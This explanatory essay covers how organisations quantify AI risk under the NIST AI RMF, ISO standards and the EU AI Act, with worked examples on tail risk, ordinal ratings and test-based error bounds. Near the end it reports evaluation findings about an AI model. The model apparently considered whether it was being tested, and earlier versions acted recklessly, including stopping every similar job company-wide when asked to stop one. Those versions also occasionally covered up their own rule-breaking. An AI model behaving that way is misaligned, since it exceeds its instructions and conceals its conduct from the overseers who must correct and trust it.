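# Quantifying AI Risk in the Measure and Manage Functions of Risk Management Frameworks

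## Risk, uncertainty and what a risk management framework does

An AI risk management framework is a set of practices that an organisation can follow to find out what harm an AI system might do, judge how serious that harm is, reduce it, and decide whether to use the system at all. Many organisations have adopted the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST released version 1.0 for voluntary use in January 2023 and still offers that version on its website while a revision is in progress.

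Organisations that follow the NIST framework measure their risks, rank them, treat them and decide whether to deploy. NIST gives no formula for these steps. Organisations that want numerical estimates have to borrow methods from fields with a longer history of rare disasters, such as nuclear power and finance, which only works if everyone means the same thing by "risk".

### Three questions

The definition that most of these methods share comes from two American risk analysts who drew on studies of nuclear reactors. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, hold that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the opening question is a scenario. Write s for the scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage, and one line of the analysis is the triplet (s, p, x).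 The risk is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

In plain words, risk means the harms that might occur, how likely each is and how bad each would be.

In an invented example, a hospital group with ten sites is considering an AI triage assistant, a program that sorts patients by urgency based on the symptoms they report. It would handle 200,000 patient contacts a year. The group's managers fear that the assistant will mark an urgent case as non-urgent, that patient records will leak, and that a faulty model update will degrade triage at all ten sites at once. These are scenarios (s). Until someone estimates the probability (p) and consequences (x) of each, the managers can't tell how large the risks are.

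Filling in the columns takes judgment. "A leak of patient records" could mean one misdirected letter or the theft of the entire database, and no single x fits both. Kaplan and Garrick therefore treat each scenario as a category that an analyst can split further, and they advise keeping the categories from overlapping so that no event appears on the list twice. They also let x include several kinds of damage. For the hospital group, these might be deaths, breaches of privacy and financial losses, which an analyst can list without first converting them to a common unit.

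A harder problem is that no list of scenarios is complete. Critics of a well-known reactor safety study worried about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of, and Kaplan and Garrick concede the point. Their remedy is to add a line to the table, labelled "other", with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that nothing in the "other" category has happened yet. This evidence gets stronger as the record gets longer, so it is worth something for reactors with many years of operation but very little for a triage assistant that no hospital has switched on. Kaplan and Garrick also reply, fairly, that every alternative has an "other" line, including, in the hospital's case, continuing to triage patients as it does now.

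They also distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but crossing it in an ocean liner carries little risk because the liner is a safeguard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never eliminates it.

NIST's definition is close to this one. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the chapter of the framework that sets out its basic terms, NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick keep probability and damage in separate columns, while NIST combines them without specifying how. NIST also differs in counting good consequences as well as bad ones, following the international standard ISO 31000. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues object that many experts reject this, and that ISO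 31000 focuses on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the harms of advanced AI also fall on people outside the organisation. They prefer ISO/IEC Guide 51, an older safety standard that covers only harm.

### Why the average is not enough

The obvious way to combine probability and loss is to multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the size of its loss, then add up the products to get the expected loss. Engineers routinely use this measure, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an online textbook, presents it as an often-used definition of risk itself, with a unit such as euros per year.

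Kaplan and Garrick call that definition misleading, and an example shows why. Suppose a company's software has two possible faults. Fault A has a 50% chance of occurring in any given year and would cost $20,000. Fault B has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $10 million. Both have an expected loss of $10,000 a year (0.5 × $20,000 for A and 0.001 × $10 million for B).

| Chance, in one year, of losing at least | Fault A | Fault B |
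|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| $1 million | 0 | 0.1% |
| $10 million | 0 | 0.1% |
| *Expected loss* | *$10,000* | *$10,000* |

A company with $1 million in reserve can pay for A every year and carry on, but a single occurrence of B would put it out of business. Its record will probably make B look like the safer fault, because over ten years the company has a 99.9% chance of experiencing A at least once and a 99% chance of never experiencing B.

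The upper rows of the table trace what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, which gives, for every size of loss, the chance of losing that much or more. They argue that the curve is the risk, and that averaging it loses most of the information. The curves for A and B cross, so neither risk is simply bigger than the other. Only B has tail risk, the part of a risk that lies in rare, very large losses. For some kinds of harm, the tail extends much further than one bad outcome with a known price.

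Expected loss is still useful when losses are numerous and independent. An insurer that covers thousands of companies against fault A, each independent of the rest, will pay out close to the average every year and can use that average to set its prices. The hospital group's triage errors are similar, since they affect patients one at a time across 200,000 contacts, and a yearly average describes them fairly well. It is a poor description of the harm from a faulty update, which reaches ten sites at once.

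### Bad luck and ignorance

Probabilities can express both aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) uses the example of a coin. Uncertainty about the outcome of a single toss is aleatory, and uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from limited data. The 20% forecast sounds more definite but is based on less knowledge.

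At the hospital group's volume, a fault that affects one contact in 200,000 will occur once a year on average. If the cases are independent, about 37% of years will have none and about 26% will have two or more. This variation is aleatory, so further study cannot remove it. Uncertainty about whether the true rate is one in 200,000 or one in 20,000 is epistemic, and testing can reduce it.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is how often something would happen over many repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of confidence. An analyst who does not know a scenario's frequency can put a probability distribution over it, which turns the single risk curve into a family of curves. The analyst can then say, for example, "we are 90% confident that losses of this size or worse happen no more than once in fifty years." The 90% is the analyst's degree of confidence in that claim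 about the world, given the evidence. If a report gives only "once in fifty years," readers cannot tell how uncertain the estimate is.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can shift. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly notes that a richer model can reveal a pattern in what looked like noise. For example, triage errors might seem random until somebody notices that they cluster among patients who describe chest pain in unusual words. Engineers can then treat part of the apparent randomness as a defect and fix it.

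More data does not always help, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever shrinks as data accumulates. Some of it remains however many observations come from the same source, yet disappears with one observation from a different source. The uncertainty about the faulty update is plausibly of this kind. A modest test of the replacement model could reveal far more about how it will behave than a million more contacts handled by today's model.

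Touzet and colleagues judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and developers cannot fully explain the inner workings of the systems they train. A wide range therefore represents this uncertainty more honestly than a single figure. NIST cautions that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is either high or low.

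### Ratings and quantities

Many organisations rate each risk from 1 to 5 instead of estimating probabilities. Touzet and colleagues distinguish qualitative methods, which use descriptive categories and rating scales, from quantitative methods, which base estimates on measurement and statistics. A semi-quantitative approach falls between the two and assigns numbers to verbal judgments. Their example of this approach is the UK's National Risk Register, a government survey that compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

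A 1-to-5 rating is an ordinal scale, which only ranks things. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Dollars, patients and minutes of delay are on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal steps, so $20 is twice $10. Quantities on a ratio scale can be added together and multiplied by probabilities. A spreadsheet can do the same arithmetic on ordinal ratings, but the results aren't meaningful.

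When ratings show only order, comparisons between their sums can depend on which numbers are used as labels. Suppose a reviewer rates two systems on two harms each, using a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is worse. System X gets 3 and 3, and System Y gets 1 and 5, so both total 6. The reviewer could just as well have labeled the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. X would then total 8 and Y 17, so Y would look worse. With the labels 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, X would total 16 and Y 11, so X would look worse, even though neither system has changed. Converting budgets from dollars to euros can't change which total is larger, because it multiplies every entry by the same factor.

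Ratings are still a quick way to sort a long list of risks when there is no data. They are more informative when each grade stands for a stated range, such as one to ten events a year for a likelihood of 4, because an analyst can then calculate with the range.

### What a framework adds

None of these definitions tells an organisation who should do the estimating, when, or what should follow from the answer. A framework organises that work. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides it into four functions:

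- **Govern:** the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture that takes risk seriously, and this work runs through the other three functions.
- **Map:** staff establish what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect, and identify the risks that follow.
- **Measure:** they analyse, test and track those risks, using numbers, qualitative judgment or a mixture.
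- **Manage:** they put resources into the risks that matter most, choose how to respond, and decide whether to go ahead.

NIST does not intend the actions under these headings as a checklist. Users can take the functions in any order, though most would start with Map once governance is in place, and NIST expects them to go through the functions more than once. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) matches Map, Measure and Manage to risk identification, analysis and treatment, which are stages in older accounts of risk management. In the hospital group, Map identifies the three feared harms, Measure has to provide their probabilities and sizes, and Manage turns the completed table into a decision that somebody named under Govern has to sign.

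The framework's design determines how much help the group gets with the table. A descriptive framework states the outcomes to reach and leaves methods and limits to its user, while a prescriptive framework fixes methods, limits or both. For the triage assistant, a descriptive framework might require the group to show that the system is acceptably safe. A prescriptive one might specify the test, the number of cases in it and the largest share of urgent cases the assistant may miss. A framework can also mix the two approaches, for example by fixing a limit but leaving the choice of method open. Either type can be voluntary or legally binding.

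NIST places its framework on the descriptive side. One appendix to *AI RMF 1.0* lists being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" among the framework's aims, and another describes most risk management approaches as outcome-based. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, points out that NIST prescribes no method for aggregating risks, computing composite scores or simulating rare, severe outcomes. NIST also declines to set risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation or regulator is willing to accept. The hospital group therefore has to choose its own tests, its own way of comparing a leak with a missed emergency, and its own limit on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

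## What the main frameworks require when they say measure and manage

NIST divides the four functions of its framework into numbered subcategories, seven of which deal directly with numbers. Each subcategory describes a state that an organisation should reach. Map 5.1, for example, describes an organisation whose staff have written down how likely and how large each impact is. Organisations that adopt the framework may choose which subcategories to follow, so even the most firmly worded ones are not binding.

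### What NIST asks organisations to measure

Map 5.1 comes closest to Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, probabilities and damages. It covers the likelihood and magnitude of every impact staff have identified, good or bad. NIST lets staff base these estimates on the expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the development team, and other data. It sets no unit, time period or level of precision, so the hospital group could satisfy Map 5.1 by recording the likelihood of a missed emergency either as "medium" or as a yearly rate with a range around it.

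NIST asks for more in the introduction to the Measure function, where it says testing should be rigorous and should come with measures of uncertainty, comparisons with performance benchmarks and formal reports. But because NIST also accepts qualitative methods, an organisation can still meet the description with ratings alone.

Under Measure 1.1, organisations choose metrics for the risks they have mapped, "starting with the most significant AI risks". The hospital group therefore needs a rough ranking before it has measured anything, and it can base that ranking only on the coarse estimates from Map 5.1. If those estimates are badly wrong, a serious risk may be measured last. NIST expects organisations to repeat the functions, which gives the group later chances to notice the mistake, but the first deployment decision may come before any of them.

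In Measure 1.1, NIST also asks for proper documentation of the risks that the organisation "will not – or cannot" measure. For example, the group might decline to measure leaks of patient records because a security audit is expensive, and be unable to measure the effect of a model update that the vendor has not built yet. NIST does not specify a substitute for the missing number in either case. Under Measure 3.2, the organisation also considers ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess or have no metric yet. For the model update, that could mean logging every change the vendor makes and every near miss that follows. The log would not yield a probability at first, but it might give staff an early warning.

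The list of unmeasured risks could be long. In section 1.2.1 of the framework (numbered 1.1.1 on the website), NIST describes why AI risks are hard to measure, and most of the reasons apply to the triage assistant. The hospital group would buy it from a vendor that may measure risk differently and may not disclose its method. Results from a controlled trial may differ from those in a crowded emergency department. Some risks are latent early in a system's life and grow as it changes. The model's workings may be opaque, and there is no consensus on reliable metrics. NIST also warns that people can oversimplify a metric, game it, or overlook differences between the groups affected. For example, an assistant with good average accuracy could still do badly with patients who speak little English.

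An organisation that uses AI to support or replace human decisions needs a human baseline, a measure of how well people do the same work. NIST admits that this is difficult because people and machines perform tasks differently. The hospital group can start by auditing past records to estimate how often nurses mark urgent cases as non-urgent. Without that estimate, it can't tell whether the assistant's error rate is an improvement. Even if the error rates are equal, the assistant might miss cases that any nurse would catch.

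NIST also publishes a Playbook, a voluntary companion to the framework with suggested actions for each subcategory. One suggestion, narrowing what the system does, would make the group's measurements easier. NIST explains that an open-ended chatbot has many risks that are hard to measure because its tasks and settings vary so much. A chatbot that gives templated responses along a fixed path is easier to assess. If the triage assistant asked a set list of questions and chose from a few standard outcomes, testers could cover far more of what it might do.

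### A limit that each organisation sets for itself

Measure 2.6 is the closest the framework comes to a pass mark. Before deployment, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. Comparing the risk with the tolerance requires both to be expressed in comparable terms. If the tolerance is only "low", the hospital group cannot use it to judge whether a given number of missed emergencies per year is too many.

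In section 1.2.2, NIST advises organisations to follow any existing legal, sector or professional rules on risk tolerance. Where there are none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST offers no test of what is reasonable, and adds that tolerance depends heavily on context and will probably change over time.

This lets an organisation choose a tolerance that gives it the answer it wants. NIST has users record their risk tolerance in Map 1.5, which most would reach before they measure anything, but it also lets them carry out the functions in any order. The hospital group could estimate its residual risk first, then write down a tolerance just above it, and meet Measure 2.6 on paper. A board could prevent this with almost no effort by approving a dated limit before the test results arrive, but none of the subcategories calls for it.

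NIST acknowledges that until people work out how to specify risk tolerance, a framework like its own may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings. This is a large concession, because Measure 2.6 sets no definite requirement without a tolerance. It matters most for harms to people who had no part in setting the tolerance, such as patients who never chose to have software sort them.

### From measurements to a decision

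Under Manage 1.2, an organisation prioritises the treatment of its risks by impact, likelihood, and "available resources or methods", but NIST doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get. For the triage assistant, missed emergencies are probably the most likely harm and the faulty update the most widespread, so their order could depend on whether the hospital group gives more weight to likelihood or impact. The vendor controls the updates, so the group has few direct ways to prevent a faulty one and might reasonably spend its money on a nurse who rechecks doubtful cases instead. But it could also use the resources criterion to give a grave risk low priority because it is hard to treat.

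In Section 1.2.3 of the framework, NIST advises against trying to eliminate risk entirely, since that can waste scarce resources. It suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that train on sensitive personal data or whose outputs affect people, and lower priority to systems that deal only with other computers and non-sensitive data. The triage assistant would rank high because its outputs affect people, and possibly also because it trains on sensitive personal data.

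The same section has the framework's firmest statement about stopping. NIST writes that when a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples are significant harms that are imminent, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks that are "present". The last is the hardest to apply because nearly every large system carries some chance of catastrophe, and NIST does not say how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as present.

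NIST defines residual risk in two ways. Section 1.2.3 defines it as the risk remaining after treatment, following ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk terms. Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose the rechecking nurse catches most of the assistant's missed emergencies. The few that still get through are clearly residual risk under the ISO definition, but a reader could argue that Manage 1.4 excludes them because the group has mitigated that risk. The ISO definition is safer, and it is the only one that makes sense of the comparison in Measure 2.6.

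To calculate the "sum," the group needs a common unit or some other rule for combining missed emergencies with leaked records, and NIST provides neither. NIST also does not say how to treat the risks that the group recorded as unmeasured under Measure 1.1. Leaving them out of the sum counts them as zero, although NIST cautions that an unmeasured risk may be high.

Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. This is at least the second such decision, since NIST expects an initial go/no-go choice at the end of Map. NIST's Playbook suggests that organisations regularly evaluate the costs of failures to themselves and others, quantitatively and qualitatively, to inform go/no-go decisions throughout the system's life. Under Manage 2.1, the organisation also considers alternatives that do not use AI.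 For the hospital group, the obvious one is to keep triaging patients as it does now.

### How far the CORTEX charge holds

*CORTEX* calls the NIST framework "fundamentally descriptive" because it gives no method for aggregating, ranking or simulating risks.

The criticism is correct about simulation. In the four functions and the chapter on framing risk, NIST never asks an organisation to simulate losses, estimate their distribution, or report how bad the worst cases would be. An organisation could follow every subcategory and still report only the average loss from a risk like fault B in the previous section, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin.

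The criticism also holds for aggregation, although NIST does call for a total in Manage 1.4 and gives it a use in Measure 2.6. NIST provides no method for calculating that total. This is arguably worse than not asking for one, because an organisation may add ratings from a 1-to-5 scale, report the result as a "sum", and cite the framework in its defence.

For ranking, the complaint goes too far. NIST names three criteria for priority, sets starting priorities for sensitive data and human contact, and says to stop in extreme cases. This is more than a bare instruction to rank, though it falls well short of a procedure, since two competent teams could apply it and still disagree about the order. The complaint also doesn't account for the deployment decision, which has a clear rule. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation has to state a limit, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and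 compare the two, although it has to supply both numbers itself.

*CORTEX* is sometimes careless in describing the framework. It lists the four functions correctly in one passage but lists five in another, including "Monitor" and "Document". It also repeats a criticism that the framework lags behind generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), although NIST published a separate profile of generative AI risks, with proposed actions, in July 2024, about a year before *CORTEX* appeared. These slips do not affect the paper's central complaint, which readers can check against NIST's text.

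*CORTEX* argues that, without defined metrics, engineers cannot tell whether a chatbot's fabrications are more dangerous than a gradual decline in a recommendation system. It also concedes that standards and guidelines like NIST's avoid strict scoring models on purpose, to leave organisations flexibility. NIST could fairly reply that there is no general answer, since a fabricated dosage is worse than a poor film recommendation but a fabricated film title is not. This is a good argument against a universal score, but it does not excuse the lack of a worked method that organisations could adapt to their own setting.

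NIST includes such methods in other guidance. *CORTEX* lists NIST 800-30, the agency's guide to cybersecurity risk assessments, among the quantitative tools for which AI has no equivalent. In October 2026 the agency also opened for comment a draft guide on combining technology risks across a whole enterprise. The draft covers AI, under the name "super intelligence", among other fields. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) says the approach aggregates and normalises risk information so that executives can compare technology risks with other business risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. The hospital group could use that guide alongside the AI framework, but nothing in the framework's seven subcategories would direct the group to it.

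### The ISO standards

Two international standards cover much of the same material. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, provides guidance on AI risk management, but organisations cannot be certified against it. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should decide in advance how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, how to determine the level of a risk, and how to account for combinations and sequences of risks. ISO 31000 therefore addresses aggregation more explicitly than the NIST text does, though neither gives a formula for it.

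A companion standard, IEC 31010, catalogues techniques for risk assessment. They include Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of outcomes, and measures of extreme loss borrowed from finance. An organisation using the ISO family of standards can choose from these quantitative methods but is not required to use any of them.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify organisations against it. Its central clauses use "shall", so an organisation that wants a certificate must have a risk assessment process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. It must assess the consequences of each risk for itself, for individuals and for societies, assess a realistic likelihood where applicable, compare the results with criteria it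 has set, and prioritise the risks for treatment. Management must also accept the residual risks. *CORTEX* criticises the standard for having no technical classification of AI failures and no scoreable unit of risk. That is true, but the requirement for comparable results still gives organisations a reason to fix ratings that depend on who fills in the form.

Both standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them otherwise.

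### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act, which is law, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Article 9 sets out the risk management duties for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for triaging emergency patients. If the hospital group were in the EU, its assistant would very likely count as high-risk. These duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, so the group would depend on its vendor's work.

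A provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. At least for test results, a provider therefore cannot lawfully set the threshold after seeing the outcome, a possibility that NIST leaves open. The provider must also judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable. Like NIST, the law gives no method for reaching that overall judgment, and it does not define "acceptable".

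Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. It might not cover a harm that arises because a hospital has too few nurses to follow up urgent cases.

Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 9 would apply from 2 August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for those systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers need to check the Act as amended, because the original dates may be out of date.

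The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, to turn Article 9 into working procedures. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so following a draft is not enough.

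The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most capable ones have extra duties concerning "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

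The chapter comes closest to the vocabulary of quantitative risk analysis. For each systemic risk, signatories commit to model how the harm could occur, using scenarios and methods that are at least state of the art, and then to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be quantitative or qualitative, and can take the form of a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. A developer could therefore write "probability: unlikely, impact: high" and still comply with the code.

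Signatories must also set acceptance criteria in advance. These are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must apply the criteria with a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments, decide whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable, and proceed only if they are. Capability tiers are easier to check than probabilities of harm because developers can test for them. However, they don't directly measure risk in the way the code requires signatories to estimate it, and each developer must justify the link.

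### The frameworks compared

In the table, "required" means that an organisation must do something if it is bound by the document, has signed up to it or seeks certification. "Suggested" means that the document recommends something or lists it as an outcome. Everything in the NIST framework is therefore "suggested" at most, however firm the wording.

| | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, Article 9 | EU code, safety and security chapter |
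|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measuring** | Suggested: likelihood and magnitude | Suggested: likelihood and consequences | Required: consequences, and likelihood where applicable | Required: risk estimates, and tests against preset thresholds | Required: probability and severity, in numbers or words |
| **Aggregating** | Suggested: a sum, with no method | Suggested: decide how to treat combinations | Silent | Required: a judgment of overall residual risk, with no method | Required: a judgment of overall systemic risk, with no method |
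| **Ranking** | Suggested: by impact, likelihood and resources | Suggested: an order for treatments | Required: by the organisation's own criteria | Silent | Silent across risks; tiers required within each |
| **Tail simulation** | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent; a probability distribution is one permitted format |
| **Deployment decision** | Suggested: residual risk within tolerance | Suggested: compare risk with criteria | Required: management accepts residual risk | Required: residual risk acceptable | Required: proceed only if risk is acceptable |

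The row on tail simulation is the most uniform, as none of the five documents requires an organisation to work out how bad its worst cases could be. The code's requirement for state-of-the-art methods might come to imply this if simulation becomes normal practice among developers. The *CORTEX* criticism on this point therefore applies well beyond NIST.

In all five cases in the table, the organisation chooses its own limit, although the EU rules are far stricter than NIST's about acting on it. A regulator can challenge a provider's choice under the Act, but Article 9 sets no numerical limit that the provider could exceed.

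### The revision of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) provides for regular reviews, including one with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. NIST has already started revising it. In the summer of 2026, notices on the agency's website said that version 1.0 "is being updated" and that a revised version was in progress, but gave no draft or date. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency changed on 30 September 2026, now has that title as its heading but still lists the framework under its old name.

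The known instructions for the revision have little to do with measurement. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now opens with a note that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That would clearly affect Govern 3, which names diversity, equity and inclusion. None of the seven subcategories on likelihood, metrics, tolerance, priority and residual risk mentions any of these subjects, so a revision that did only what the plan specifies would leave them unchanged. NIST changes the first digit of the version number only for major revisions, so version 1.1 would suggest light editing and version 2.0 more extensive changes.

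More of the agency's work on measurement is appearing in separate documents:

- In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile of the framework for critical infrastructure, which is to point operators towards specific risk management practices.
- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft on testing and evaluation in August, linked it to the AI framework's own call for such testing, and invited comments until 6 October.
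- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November with a request for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the increase in a risk factor that comes from access to an AI system.

NIST says it will update *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on the Measure function, after revising the framework. Until then, organisations have to look elsewhere for a way to turn a test result into the likelihood that Map 5.1 calls for.

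## Turning test results and expert judgment into probabilities

A test score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right, while a risk estimate requires the probability that people will be harmed over a period of real use. To convert a score into a risk estimate, an analyst has to know how often the tested situation arises in practice, whether the system behaves there as it did in the test, and how often a failure leads to harm. The gap between score and risk is fairly small for the hospital group's triage assistant, because a test case can closely resemble a real patient contact, so staff can estimate the error rate by counting errors. The gap is far wider for a test of hacking skill, because the harm also depends on how many criminals use the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. Analysts have to use judgment to estimate much of this.

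### Counting failures

Suppose the assistant handles n test cases without a dangerous error, meaning an urgent case that it marks as non-urgent. If its true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The table applies this rule to the hospital group's 200,000 contacts a year, using illustrative figures.

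| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Dangerous errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.2 |

The group could run 3,000 tests, see no errors, and still be unable to rule out 200 dangerous errors a year, though the true figure is probably lower. An analyst who initially treated every error rate as equally likely would end with an average estimate of about one in 3,000, or 67 errors a year, and be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. A single error in the 3,000 tests would raise that upper bound to about 0.16%, or roughly 320 errors a year.

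The more familiar margin of error doesn't help here. Evaluators usually calculate it from how much the results vary, so when all 3,000 answers are correct, the margin is zero.

Demonstrating a very low error rate takes a lot of testing. Showing that the assistant makes fewer than one dangerous error in a million contacts would take about three million tests with no dangerous errors. If a clinician needed five minutes to check each answer, the checking would take 250,000 hours.

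The group can learn more from each test by using only urgent cases, since only these can be wrongly marked as non-urgent. If one contact in twenty were urgent, there would be 10,000 urgent contacts a year, and 3,000 tests on urgent cases without an error would lower the upper bound from 200 errors a year to ten. But the group would have to identify the urgent cases by what later happened to the patients, because the nurses' original labels would leave out the emergencies that nurses had missed, which may well be the hardest ones.

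### Why a clean run can mislead

The 3/n bound holds only for cases like the ones in the test. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3 on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. Generalised accuracy has a larger margin of error because a different selection of questions would have produced a different score, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. The hospital group needs generalised accuracy, because its future patients will not be the ones in the test.

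Even generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those tested. Suppose all the group's test cases come from patients who describe their symptoms in fluent English, but 2% of real contacts come from patients who don't, and the assistant makes a dangerous error in one in ten of those contacts. That would mean 400 errors a year, twice the supposed upper bound, and more tests of the same kind would never detect any of them.

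Scores can also be too high because a developer has trained a model on the test questions, perhaps by accident. In July 2026, NIST began a testing programme that uses data developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The hospital group could do the same on a small scale by never showing its test cases to the vendor.

Correlated failures are a separate problem because they reduce the effective number of tests. If the 3,000 cases were ten rewordings each of 300 patients' stories, and the assistant was either right on all ten versions of a story or wrong on all ten, the group would effectively have run 300 tests. The bound would then be 1%, or 2,000 errors a year.

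NIST demonstrates a method, generalised linear mixed models, that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently, so repeating one would add less information than repeating a logic question.

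Anthropic found an extreme case of correlation between trials while testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of users in April 2026. The tests measured how well the model could turn Firefox crashes into working attacks. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, even when the trials started from different categories of crash, so a large number of successes was mostly evidence about those two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, surprisingly did better than it had with the bugs present.

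Software updates also weaken the evidence, because 3,000 tests of one version without a failure put no upper limit on the chance that the vendor's next update is faulty.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found evidence that, in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic thinks this share is low enough, given its other evidence, that it still has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model. The finding does not show that the model behaved any better in those transcripts. If it did, the tests measured a different error rate from the one users will experience, and running more tests would not correct the difference.

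Some tests miss problems because they are too short or too simple. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes acted recklessly during long sessions on networked computers, and Anthropic's automated audits did not reproduce such sessions well. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs across the company. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first used them internally.

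Monitoring real use can cover a number of cases that tests rarely reach. Anthropic found clear cases of earlier versions of the model covering up their own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. That count excludes any cover-ups the monitoring missed, and the company cautions that the rate may be higher in other settings. The count was also available only after the company had begun using the model, too late to inform the first deployment decision.

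### Key risk indicators

Analysts can't give a new model to 3,000 criminal gangs and count the successful attacks. For risks like this, they use key risk indicators, which are measurements, such as benchmark scores, that serve as evidence about a risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) discuss four kinds in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management and also employs Touzet and Papadatos.

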